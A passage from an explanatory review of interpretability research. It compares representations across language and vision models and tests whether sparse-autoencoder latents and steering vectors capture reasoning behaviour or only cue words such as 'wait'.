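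Some decline is expected because a larger collection makes the test stricter, but pairs of models that take the same kind of input kept their agreement as the collection grew. Agreement between image and text models stayed stable only if the neighbourhood grew too, to 1 percent of the collection. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and text models share coarse categories but arrange the details differently. They also found that, among recent language models, better ones no longer agree more with vision models. These results are not strong evidence against two language models sharing detailed features.

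Many comparisons use centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead of nearest neighbours. Let X and Y contain two models' activations for the same inputs, with one row per input and the average row subtracted. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if the models arrange the inputs identically up to a rotation and an overall scale, and 0 if there is no linear relation between them. Suppose each model has just one number per input, and the first model's numbers for three inputs are 1, 0 and −1. A second model with 2, 0 and −2 scores 1, and a model with 1, 1 and −2 scores 3²/(2 × 6) = 0.75.

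A high CKA score needs to be compared with a baseline. According to Koepke and colleagues' summary of *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), CKA is sensitive to network size, and calibrating it against unrelated representations removes most of the evidence for convergence in overall layout. Nearest-neighbour agreement remains after calibration. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) also points out that researchers usually report the best score over all pairs of layers, which hides where the agreement arises.

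*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a more basic objection, which philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose an internal state occurs when an animal sees a horse, and also when it sees a cow in poor light. We can't tell from correlations alone whether the state means "horse" or "horse or dimly lit cow". Similarity scores have the same limitation because they are built from correlations. The paper suggests looking at what representations do in a task.

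### Running half of one model and half of another

Stitching comes closer to testing whether shared features do the same work. In its full form, a researcher runs the early layers of model A, passes the activations through a fitted map, and feeds the result into the later layers of model B. If the predictions are still good, B's later layers can use what A's early layers produced. Huh and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment on image models in which early layers were easier to exchange than late ones.

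Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, stitched together pairs of different-sized models from the same family, using Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2. For each pair, they trained two affine maps between the models' activations, one in each direction, with a penalty when mapping activations to the other model and back did not restore the originals.

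The stitched models worked, but they predicted text less well than the smaller model alone. Starting in GPT-2 small and finishing in GPT-2 medium gave an average prediction loss of 3.08 (lower is better), compared with 3.07 for the small model alone and 2.77 for the medium one. The medium model's later layers could therefore use the small model's activations, but they couldn't make up for what the small model hadn't computed. The gap was larger in Gemma, where starting in the 2B model and finishing in the 9B model gave a loss of 3.28, compared with 2.52 for the 2B model alone.

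The same maps can convert a whole SAE. To apply the small model's SAE to the large model, one maps the large model's activation down, runs the SAE and maps the reconstruction back up. All the maps are affine, so these steps combine into a single new SAE with converted encoder and decoder directions. Gemma 2 2B's SAE left 21 percent of the variance unexplained in its own model and 42 percent in the 9B model after conversion. Part of this loss is unavoidable, because the converted directions span no more dimensions than the small model has. Starting training from a converted SAE still cut the computation needed to reach about 90 percent explained variance by 30 to 50 percent in Pythia.

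Chen and colleagues moved probes from Pythia 70M to Pythia 160M. The probes worked fairly well on most of the eight classification tasks, but not on those about code and human languages. Retraining the probes on the same converted latents brought accuracy close to that of the larger model's own SAE, so the latents still contained the information and only the old probes' way of combining them had failed.

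For steering, Chen and colleagues computed directions for 20 European languages and moved them between the two Gemma models. They then counted how often the model replied in the target language to prompts that didn't ask for it:

| Language | 9B model, own vector | 9B model, vector from 2B | 2B model, own vector | 2B model, vector from 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% | 81% | 79% |
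| Spanish | 80% | 69% | 74% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% | 69% | 48% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% | 85% | 48% |
| Latvian | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| French | 9% | 69% | 83% | 77% |

The map missed a Greek feature that both models have, which was also a concern with the exclusivity score. Each model's own Greek vector works very well, but the 2B model's vector has almost no effect in the 9B model. Vectors for languages that are common in web text transferred better than those for rare languages, as that concern would predict.

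For French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese, the borrowed vectors worked far better than the 9B model's own. Something must have gone wrong with the 9B model's vectors for these languages, so they are a poor benchmark, and averages over all 20 languages are hard to interpret.

Transfer was also weaker when Chen and colleagues steered the chat versions of the Gemma models to follow formatting instructions. They suspect that the map handles chat prompts badly because they trained it on web text, which lacks the special markers between turns.

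### Structural and semantic features

Chen and colleagues also looked at which latents transfer from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium. They had a chat model rewrite each sentence five times, keeping the structure but changing the content. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" could become a sentence about someone fostering cats, dogs and fish. A latent for the last comma in a list fires on both sentences, but a latent for food fires on only the first. They classified latents that fired on every version as structural and the rest as semantic.

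To compare a latent before and after conversion, the researchers multiplied its activation on each token by how strongly its direction promotes the token that actually comes next, then correlated these products between the two models. This measure captures when the latent fires and its direct effect on the output, but not its effects through later layers.

Structural latents mostly transferred well, while semantic latents tended to transfer either very well or very badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that a larger model uses its extra dimensions mainly for more specific meanings, while the more basic features of language stay similar. How often a latent fires could also explain part of the difference, since a latent that fires on all six versions of a sentence probably fires often in general, and the map fits common directions best.

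A feature can keep its old function in a larger model and also acquire another. When one latent in GPT-2 small fires, a later attention head attends to the marker at the start of the text instead of the other tokens, which in effect switches the head off. After conversion to GPT-2 medium, the latent did the same to a head there. But Chen and colleagues found that it could also switch attention on in GPT-2 medium, and they have no explanation for this.

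### Why probes and steering vectors move differently

Probes and steering vectors are both directions in activation space, but they transfer between models by different rules. Suppose a fitted map gives model B's activation from model A's as h_B ≈ M h_A + b, and a second map goes back, h_A ≈ N h_B + c. A steering vector s from model A is a change in activation, so the constant b cancels and the vector becomes Ms in model B. A probe w from model A turns an activation into a score. To get the same score from B's activation, we first map that activation back to A, which gives the probe Nᵀw.

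For example, suppose B's activations are identical to A's except that the first of the two entries is twice as large. The steering vector (1, 1) in A becomes (2, 1) in B. The probe (1, 1), which adds A's two entries, becomes (0.5, 1), because B's first entry must be halved before adding. The two rules agree only when the models' activations differ by a rotation.

Chen and colleagues used both rules but tested probes and steering vectors on different pairs of models. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, moved probes and steering vectors between the same three models: Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B. They fitted the maps on neutral Wikipedia text and tested directions for truthfulness and positive sentiment.

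Sadeghi and Becker found that even within one model, the best probe was not the best steering vector. A simple steering vector is the average activation for true answers minus the average for false ones. A good probe adjusts this difference to give less weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot for other reasons. The best probes ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 96 to 98 percent of the time. To compare steering, Sadeghi and Becker set the strengths so that both directions affected unrelated text equally. For truthfulness, the probe direction changed the model's preference for true answers only 21 to 64 percent as much as the simple difference did.

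To measure transfer, they compared each moved direction with the target model's own. Moved probes kept 81 to 91 percent of the target probe's advantage over chance. For instance, if the target's own probe ranks pairs correctly 96 percent of the time and the moved one 90 percent, the moved probe keeps (0.90 − 0.50)/(0.96 − 0.50) = 87 percent. Moved steering vectors kept 44 to 93 percent of the effect of the target's own vectors, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. The gap was larger for a third concept, whether the model can answer a question at all, where the probes kept 89 to 96 percent and the steering vectors 30 to 79 percent.

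This fits the idea that models are more alike in what they represent than in how they use it, but the evidence isn't conclusive. Nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker set in advance. The probes' scores were nearly perfect, which makes small losses look even smaller. On a scale that corrects for this, the probes kept 65 to 79 percent of their performance and beat the steering vectors in nine comparisons. The maps also fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts less well than neutral text, which may explain some of the lost steering effect.

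### Directions from the Jacobian lens

Those steering vectors came from labelled examples. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026 for Claude models, instead finds a direction for each word from its effect on the output. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) uses the lens to compare 45 open language, vision and multimodal models.

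A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Here it records how much each entry of the final activations changes when an entry at an earlier layer changes slightly. The rates depend on the text, so the lens averages them over many texts and positions:

J = average of Σ ∂h_final(q)/∂h(p)

v = Jᵀu

h(p) is the activation at the chosen layer and position p, and the sum covers p and every later position q. The vector u is the one the model uses to score a particular word at the output, and v is the direction at the earlier layer that raises that score most. Suppose the layers in between turn a small change (a, b) into (a, 2a + b), and the word's score is the sum of the two final entries, so u = (1, 1). The score then changes by 3a + b, and v is (3, 1).

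Murphy and Brostow first tested whether models arrange these word vectors alike. Across 23 language models from five families, the average similarity between families, measured by CKA, rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 in late layers. Some of that similarity doesn't depend on what the layers learned, because the score was still 0.57 when Murphy and Brostow reset the layers to random values and kept only the trained output vectors.

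Murphy and Brostow then fitted a rotation between pairs of models on 6,000 words and used it to move the vectors of 300 other words from one model to the other. Steering towards "dog" should also make "puppy" more likely, and affect "carburetor" much less. They compared these side effects of the moved vector with those of the receiving model's own vector. The rank correlation was 0.78 at middle depth and 0.72 in late layers, about 92 percent of what the best linear map achieved. Since a rotation can't stretch or shear the space, this is good evidence that the models arrange their word directions in much the same way.

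In the same study, when two models were each steered with their own vector for the same word, the side effects in the two models correlated at only 0.44 to 0.45. A vector moved from one model to another can therefore act much like the receiving model's own vector, even though the two models respond rather differently to the word's direction.

The rotation also worked between some language and vision models. Murphy and Brostow took vectors from four language models and added them to half of an image in Qwen3-VL 2B, a vision-language model. The model named the new object in that half only in 92 percent of tests, compared with 100 percent when they used its own vectors. For image classifiers that had never learned from text, moved vectors had only 20 to 23 percent of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors, and two-thirds of that effect also went to related classes. Self-supervised vision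 models, which don't learn to output words or classes, showed no clear agreement with language models under the lens.

Each direction in the lens corresponds to a single word, and an average over texts can miss a feature that has opposite effects in different contexts. The results therefore may not hold for more abstract features, such as one that detects mistakes in an argument.

### Similarity in early and late layers

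Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, argue that different models process input similarly but reason differently. They ran 16 instruction-tuned models from eight families on 800 problems in maths, science, common sense and common misconceptions. They used CKA to measure how similar the internal representations were between every pair of 14 of the models. The other two, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, served as a check on scale. For each model, they located the first layer at which a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Average similarity was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it.

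Usama and Chang call this a "generation gap", but "early-late layer gap" is a clearer name because the gap is unrelated to model generations. They conclude that interpretability findings about how models process input should carry over between models, but findings about reasoning in late layers probably won't.

The high similarity in early layers is weaker evidence than it appears, because untrained models with random weights had a higher average CKA across layers (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). A score of 0.875 could therefore come largely from the shared transformer design and identical input, even if the models learned no features in common. Usama and Chang accept this point and infer that training makes models less similar.

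The late-layer figure has problems too. Usama and Chang read the activations at the last token of the problem, before the model had written anything. Models usually solve multi-step maths problems by writing out the steps, so most of the reasoning hadn't happened yet. Late layers at that position also prepare the first word of the reply. If one model tends to begin with a number and another with "Let's", their activations may differ even if they then solve the problem the same way.

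Another analysis in the same paper gives a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. Murphy and Brostow also found high similarity in late layers, with a CKA of 0.76 for activations on ordinary text snippets. Late layers don't generally seem to diverge, so the drop may depend on the prompts, the token position or how Usama and Chang divided the layers.

Similarity was also higher on problems that most models failed (0.897) than on problems that most solved (0.830). Maths was the exception, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that models spread their attention more evenly over a problem they can't solve, which makes their activations more alike. They suggest that maths differs because it allows fewer correct methods, but they haven't tested this independently. Since models can be more alike on problems they get wrong, similarity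 isn't a sign that they have found the right answer.

Usama and Chang also tested whether models share information about correctness. A probe trained to predict whether one model's answers were correct was 66 percent accurate on other models, only about 3 points better than the 62.9 percent achieved by always guessing the more common outcome. When they removed the activation directions that the probe relied on, only 1.5 percent of answers changed, but this test used just the five problems that all 14 models had solved. On a larger set of problems that at least ten models had solved, 5.5 percent of answers changed.

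They take this to mean that the models share the information without using it to answer. That may be right, but the transferred signal was weak to begin with. A signal that a model will probably answer correctly could also reflect how easy the problem looks, and the model wouldn't need that signal to work out the answer.

### A circuit pattern in Qwen3 and Gemma 3

A different approach is to find the important features in each model separately and compare how they work together. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, did this for language-model agents that store facts between conversations. The agent extracts facts from a conversation ("write"), decides which facts to add, update, delete or keep ("manage"), and later uses them to answer questions ("read").

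Mao and colleagues used transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict the output of a layer's feed-forward block from its input. (The feed-forward block is the part of a layer that processes each token separately.) They traced which transcoder latents contributed to each operation, then set the ten most frequently recurring ones to zero on new examples. The causal gap is how much more this changed the probability of the model's preferred output than removing random latents from the same layers. They first did this in Qwen3, then repeated the search from scratch in Gemma 3:

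| Model | Write | Manage | Read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.004 | 0.259 | 0.012 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.697 | 0.417 | 0.374 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

In both families, the smallest model had latents with a clear effect on managing facts, but none with a clear effect on writing or reading them. The 4B models had such latents for all three operations, and writing and reading shared a group of them in late layers. This is stronger evidence of a shared function than similar activations would be, because the latents affected the output in each model. However, Mao and colleagues didn't match individual latents between the families, so they compared how the computation was organised, not the features themselves.

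The small models may have shown no effect partly because of the limit of ten latents. Qwen3 0.6B answered 34 percent of the questions correctly, so it must have been able to use stored facts somehow. In larger Qwen3 models, the gap for writing grew when Mao and colleagues removed more latents, which suggests that many latents contributed, and the same could be true of the smallest model. The order also depends on the memory system, since latents for writing already had an effect in Qwen3 0.6B with a second system that stores facts in a more structured form.

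## Testing whether a reasoning feature tracks reasoning

Researchers have to identify reasoning features before they can tell whether reasoning models have features that other models lack. A chain of thought differs from ordinary text in vocabulary as well as content, so a latent that activates on it may represent either the act of checking an earlier step or just a word such as "wait".

Many researchers pick candidate latents by running a model on reasoning traces and on ordinary text, then keeping the latents whose activity differs most. Others look for latents that are active around words typical of reasoning. *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (2025) ranks crosscoder latents by how specific they are to a distilled model, which is trained on another model's reasoning traces. Some of the top latents got labels such as "self-reflection", often tied to the word "wait", but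 latents at the opposite end of the ranking sometimes fired in reasoning contexts too.

### Latents that fire around ten words

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They looked for words that are much more common in R1's solutions than in reference solutions to the same problems. From these they chose ten: "alternatively", "hmm", "maybe", "wait", "perhaps", "let me", "therefore", "however", "but" and "another". They then trained an SAE with 65,536 latents on layer 19, using chat conversations and reasoning traces in equal parts, and scored each latent:

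ReasonScore = p_near × H^0.7 − p_far

Here p_near is the latent's share of the dictionary's average activity from two tokens before each of the ten words to three tokens after, and p_far is its share everywhere else. H measures how evenly the latent's activity spreads over the ten words, from 0 for a single word to 1 for all ten equally. Suppose a latent has 0.4 percent of the activity near the words and 0.1 percent elsewhere. If it fires equally around all ten, it scores 0.003. If it fires around only two of them, H is 0.3 and the score drops to 0.0007.

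Galichin and colleagues read examples for the 200 highest-scoring latents and kept 46 that seemed to mark uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They steered with each of these on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Nine raised accuracy by at least half a point, 29 changed little and eight lowered it by up to 4 points. They then tested the best nine, plus one that shortened answers, on two more benchmarks, the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and the science questions of GPQA Diamond. In a separate experiment, they banned the model from writing the ten words while it reasoned.

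| Condition | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 53.3% | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Amplifying an uncertainty latent | 66.7% | 95.0% | 53.0% |
| Amplifying a reflection latent | 56.7% | 95.4% | 52.0% |
| Banning the ten words | 20.0% | 86.6% | 41.9% |
| Banning random words (average of ten sets) | 48.6% | 89.4% | 48.5% |

The evidence for the steering gains is weaker than it looks. The AIME gain is four problems out of 30, and the MATH-500 gains come from latents chosen for doing well on MATH-500. Galichin and colleagues compared steering only against an unsteered baseline, so it is unclear how random latents would have done. They also report identical unsteered scores for the two experiments, although they describe one set as majority votes over four answers and the other as single-answer accuracy. If the baseline is really single-answer accuracy, the majority vote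 would explain some of the gain.

The effect on length is easier to accept. One latent lengthened the reasoning on MATH-500 from about 3,900 to 4,700 tokens. (The uncertainty latent in the table slightly shortened the reasoning on all three benchmarks, so longer reasoning can't explain its higher scores.)

Galichin and colleagues included the word ban to answer the objection that the ten words are superficial markers. The ban shows that writing these words helps the model reach correct answers, but not what the latents near them represent. If a model tends to recheck its work after writing "wait", a latent that only makes "wait" more likely could still lengthen the reasoning and change the score.

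They also argue that reasoning training created the latents. Using the stage-wise method of Bricken and colleagues, they started with an SAE trained on the base model, Llama 3.1 8B, and finetuned it in two stages, switching to the reasoning model and to reasoning text in either order. They counted each of the 46 latents as present if the SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. None were present with the base model and ordinary text, and 4 percent were present with the base model and reasoning text. With both the reasoning model and reasoning text, 51 or 60 percent were present, depending on the order.

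For the reasoning model on ordinary text, the figure was again zero. The model had already finished its reasoning training, so the latents were presumably missing because the SAE was trained on too little text that activates them. The relevant comparison is therefore between the two models on reasoning text, where the gap is large. Galichin and colleagues acknowledge, however, that a feature whose direction only rotated during training would fall below the threshold and look new.

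### Looking for behaviours without a word list

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, wanted to avoid defining reasoning by particular words. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B answer 500 maths problems, split the answers into steps of about a sentence, and trained a small SAE on the activations at the end of each step. Labels came in only afterwards. GPT-5 sorted the steps into reflection (checking earlier work), backtracking (switching to another approach) and everything else, and Zhang and colleagues averaged the directions of the latents most specific to reflection into one vector, w. They then edited the activation at the end of each step while the model was answering:

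h′ = h + αw(wᵀh)

With α = −1, the edit removes everything along w, and a positive α amplifies it. On AIME 2025, the number of reflection steps rose steadily with α:

| α | −1.5 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection steps | 58.6 | 73.6 | 90.5 | 131.0 | 166.9 |

The same vector worked on science and logic questions, which the SAE had not seen in training. It clearly controls something, but that may be quite shallow. Zhang and colleagues took the vector from the model's final layer, so the edit can directly change only the next token, which is the first token of the next step. The measurement has a similar weakness. GPT-5's labels agreed with a simple keyword search on more than 85 percent of steps, and the keywords for reflection included "wait", "verify" and "make sure". Zhang and colleagues cite this agreement as evidence that the labels are reliable. However, it also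 means that if a vector only made the model open more steps with "Wait", this would register as an increase in reflection.

Another vector came from a search, without behaviour labels, for latents that make the model more certain of its next token. Steering with this "confidence" vector cut reflection steps from 90.5 to 33.8 and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9, while accuracy fell from 23.3 to 20 percent, or one problem in 30. Words like "Wait" and "Alternatively" became rarer at the start of steps, and numbers became more common. If a model can drop most of its reflective steps and solve nearly as many problems, counting those steps is a poor measure of how much useful reasoning it does.

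### How sparsity can favour the cue

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, give a reason to expect SAEs to pick up words such as "wait" instead of the reasoning that goes with them. They model an activation during reasoning as

h = av + bg

where v is the direction of a cue that recurs in most traces, and g stands for everything that varies from one trace to another, spread at random over m other directions. They assume the dictionary already contains all the right directions, so that any loss comes from the sparsity penalty alone. With a penalty of λ per unit of strength, the best code shrinks each coordinate by λ/2 and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that.

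For example, suppose the cue has strength 1 and the rest of the reasoning has the same total length, divided equally over 100 directions. Each of those directions then has a strength of only 0.1. If λ/2 is 0.2, the cue survives at 0.8 and the other 100 coordinates all vanish. When the strengths are random, a few coordinates will exceed the threshold, but Ma and colleagues prove that the expected share of squared length that survives is at most

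√(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√m / (2b)

In the example, u is 2, so at most about 5 percent of the varying part survives. With 400 directions, less than 0.01 percent survives. The paper also proves a similar result for TopK.

The argument assumes that reasoning traces share nothing stable except the cue. If a model had a single direction that was active whenever it checked a step, a sparse dictionary could keep that direction as easily as the cue. The theorem shows how an SAE could miss reasoning, but Ma and colleagues offer it only to motivate their experiments.

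### Inserting a few tokens into ordinary text

Reasoning traces and ordinary web text were cut into 64-token pieces, and each latent's highest activation in each piece was recorded. Latents were then ranked by Cohen's d, the difference between a latent's average on reasoning pieces and its average on web pieces, divided by the pooled standard deviation. The top 100 were kept for each combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset.

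Next, Ma and colleagues found the tokens on which each latent fires most strongly and inserted a few of them into the web text, using several methods. In one typical case, putting three tokens at the start worked best for about 70 percent of latents. A latent that tracks reasoning should hardly respond, because adding "wait" to a web page doesn't turn it into reasoning. They again measured the response with Cohen's d, now between the altered and unaltered text, with thresholds of 0.2 for a small effect and 0.8 for a large one.

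They ran 22 configurations in all. In the 14 main ones, between 45 and 90 percent of the candidates responded. That range counts small effects, and it takes each latent's strongest result from all the insertion methods. Large effects were less common:

| Model | Candidates with a large effect | Candidates with any effect |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 25–46% | 59–77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26–37% | 67–83% |
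| Gemma 3 4B | 39–66% | 72–90% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23–54% | 45–83% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6–8% | 43–46% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1–2% | 43–56% |

The ranges cover the different layers and datasets. Gemma 3's candidates depend on individual tokens far more than Gemma 2's. However, the SAEs come from two suites with different training recipes, and the layers also differ, so the gap may not be due to the model generation.

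The two Llama rows are more informative because Llama 3.1 8B is the base model from which DeepSeek made its distilled version. The base model's candidates separated reasoning from web text at least as well as the distilled model's, with an average d of 0.85 and 1.02 on the two datasets, against 0.68 and 0.78. The SAEs differ here as well, but the result shows that a latent can separate reasoning text from web text in a model without this reasoning training.

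### One latent from selection to rejection

Latents that didn't respond to inserted tokens went on to a second test, in which Gemini 3 Pro searched for counterexamples. The following example applies the whole procedure to one latent, using invented activations.

Suppose the latent's highest activation averages 4 on reasoning traces and 2 on web text, with a typical spread of 2. Its d is (4 − 2)/2 = 1, which puts it among the top 100. Its strongest tokens are "break", "down" and "figure". Inserting them into web text raises the average only from 2 to 2.2, a d of about 0.1. The latent passes the first test because isolated words are not enough to produce the activation seen on reasoning traces.

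Gemini then sees the top tokens and several traces with the activation at each token, and proposes that the latent detects phrases that announce a plan, such as "Let's break down". It writes ordinary text containing such phrases, perhaps a hotel advertisement that begins "Let's break down what your room includes". The text counts as a false alarm if its activation exceeds half the latent's highest activation on any reasoning trace. That maximum is 10, so the threshold is 5, and the advertisement reaches 7. Gemini also rewrites a trace that activated the latent, keeping the argument but replacing "Let's break down the problem" with "The area comes first". The rewritten trace counts as a miss if its activation stays below a tenth of the false-alarm threshold, here 0.5, and it reaches 0.3. The search can run for ten rounds but ends early once Gemini has three valid false alarms and three valid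 misses. Gemini then weighs the evidence and classifies the latent as a confound.

In the main configurations, Ma and colleagues tested 248 latents with this search, and none passed. Gemini rejected 236 with high confidence. Many responded to planning phrases like the one above, and others to formal openings such as "We are given".

### What a failed latent leaves open

These results show that a large difference in activation doesn't prove that a latent represents reasoning. They don't directly refute the claims about the 46 latents, because Ma and colleagues used Galichin and colleagues' SAE but chose its latents by Cohen's d instead of ReasonScore. ReasonScore selects latents that fire near ten words, so its latents should be at least as sensitive to those words as the ones Ma and colleagues chose, though nobody seems to have checked.

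The two groups also mean different things by a reasoning feature. Ma and colleagues require a latent to fire on reasoning in general, not to fire on other text that shares its phrases, and to keep firing under any rewording that preserves the logic. Galichin and colleagues make narrower claims. A latent for uncertainty should fire on a hesitant personal letter, which would count against it as a reasoning feature under Ma and colleagues' test. It should also stop firing if a paraphrase turns a hesitant trace into a confident proof. Running the same search on latents for simpler concepts, such as French text, would be a helpful control. If Gemini could find counterexamples for most of those too, the standard would be too strict to reveal much about reasoning in particular.

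Ma and colleagues note that the test could also miss a reasoning feature that is spread over many latents, is nonlinear, or shares a latent with a cue. The 64-token pieces are much shorter than a chain of thought that runs to thousands of tokens, so the test would miss any feature that depends on how the whole solution is going.

A latent that detects only a cue can still affect the model's behaviour. Ma and colleagues steered Gemma 3 12B with its top three candidates and describe the changes as minimal or harmful. Steering with two of them cut GPQA accuracy from 37.9 percent to 20.2 and 13.6 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), suppressing the most active latents in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B consistently disrupted the formatting of formulas and final answers. In thinking mode, the model also wrote longer passages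 with more self-commentary and less information. Latents like these affect how the model writes its reasoning, which may explain the effect on accuracy.

The positive studies don't address these tests. Zhang and colleagues published before Ma and colleagues did. In the conference version of their paper, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) keep the claim that the latents appear only after reasoning training and don't mention the criticism, but they concede that their 0.7 threshold can produce false positives and false negatives.

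## Reasoning models compared with the base models they came from

Researchers disagree about whether reasoning training gives a base model new representations and skills or only teaches it when to use those it already has.

Some behavioural evidence favours the second view. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (Harrasse, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which base models sometimes solved as many problems as their reasoning versions when each model got many attempts per problem. The base models could therefore reach the right answers, but less reliably. These results don't show whether they did so in the same way as the reasoning models, so several groups have compared the models' activations.

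### A backtracking direction in the base model

Reasoning models often backtrack, dropping a line of argument or a candidate answer and trying another. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied this behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B and its distilled version, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

They had the distilled model answer 300 prompts and asked GPT-4o to mark where it backtracked. They then ran the same texts through both models and computed a steering vector from each:

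v = average activation just before backtracking − average activation over all sampled positions

"Just before" means roughly 8 to 13 tokens earlier, usually at the start of the preceding sentence. Vectors from these positions induced more backtracking than vectors from the moment of backtracking, which suggests that the earlier vectors capture something that leads to it. At this stage, the base model only read the distilled model's text.

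At layer 10, where steering worked best, the two models' vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. That is far above chance, but about 45 percent of each vector's squared length is still perpendicular to the other vector.

Steering with the base model's vector made the distilled model backtrack about as much as steering with the distilled model's own vector did, so the two models share approximately the same direction. Neither vector made the base model backtrack, so the direction has a different causal effect in each model.

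The way Ward and colleagues measured backtracking weakens the negative result somewhat. They counted the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm", after checking that this count agreed acceptably with GPT-4o and human judges on reasoning traces. A base model that changed course with "that can't be right" would still score zero. The test shows that the base model doesn't pick up the distilled model's way of backtracking, but the vector might still make it change course using different words.

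Ward and colleagues checked whether the vectors simply made words like "wait" more likely by multiplying each vector by the matrix that turns final activations into word scores. The layer-10 vector from the base model didn't directly raise the scores of "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers did, but they were worse at inducing backtracking. The layer-10 vector also had a much larger effect than several controls, including vectors for other kinds of reasoning step. Adding random noise also increased backtracking somewhat while the text stayed coherent, so some of the vector's effect may be a general reaction to disturbed activations.

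Nobody knows what the direction represents in the base model. It is active in nearly all contexts and predicts backtracking poorly when used as a probe. Ward and colleagues found cases where the model backtracked without it and cases where it was present but the model didn't backtrack. They suspect that it is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking. It could represent doubt in the text, since base models are trained on many passages in which a writer hesitates and then changes their mind. If so, the distilled model learned to backtrack using a feature that the base model uses only to track doubt in text.

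This seems to conflict with Galichin and colleagues' claim that reasoning training created the uncertainty and reflection latents they found. Both groups could be right about what they measured, since Ward and colleagues averaged over many passages at layer 10, while Galichin and colleagues looked for individual latents at layer 19. Ward and colleagues' cosine similarity of 0.74 would also have only just passed the threshold that Galichin and colleagues used for a shared direction.

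### Steering a base model through a whole solution

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that a base model can carry out the individual steps of reasoning if something triggers each step at the right moment.

To sort the steps into types, they had reasoning models answer 12,102 questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark covering many subjects. They split the answers into about 430,000 sentences, averaged the activations over each sentence, and trained SAEs on the averages. These SAEs had only 5 to 50 latents, with three active per sentence. An SAE that small can't represent individual words or narrow topics, so its latents have to capture broad differences between sentences. A language model then named each latent from examples. Ten to 20 categories were enough to describe the sentences reasonably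 well.

The names are plausible, but others could fit too. For one dictionary of 15 categories, a person who hadn't seen the language model's names wrote equivalent names for eight categories and partly matching names for six. Where the names differed, the person tended to name a subject ("Calculate physical properties"), while the language model tended to name a type of step ("Applying Known Formulas"). Ma and colleagues' search for counterexamples would be a good way to test which description fits better.

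Venhoff and colleagues also retrained this dictionary with five seeds, and on average 93 percent of latents had a match, far more than in large SAEs. However, they mention that latents within one dictionary tended to have cosines near 1 with each other. If that is also true here, a latent could pass the usual threshold of 0.7 even when matched to the wrong latent.

Next, they fitted a steering vector for each category in the base model. Each training example is a typical sentence of that category written by the reasoning model, along with the text leading up to it. Training adjusts the vector until adding it makes the base model more likely to write that sentence and less likely to write its own continuation.

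The last step combines the two models. The base model writes the solution token by token while the reasoning model processes the same text. The SAE uses the reasoning model's activations to identify which type of step should come next, and the vector for that type then steers the base model. A revised version of the paper (July 2026) applies steering only where the two models disagree and uses a small network to set its strength.

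The main measure is the share of the accuracy gap that this hybrid closes:

recovered share = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning − base)

For example, Qwen2.5-32B solves 61.1 percent of MATH-500 alone and 81.8 percent as part of a hybrid, while its reasoning version solves 95.8 percent. The hybrid therefore recovers 20.7 points of the 34.7-point gap, or 60 percent. ORZ stands for Open-Reasoner-Zero, a series trained directly from base models with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. QwQ-32B is a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team. The revised results on MATH-500 include the following pairs.

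| Base model | Reasoning model | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning | Gap recovered | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | ORZ-0.5B | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ORZ-1.5B | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ORZ-7B | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% | 6% |
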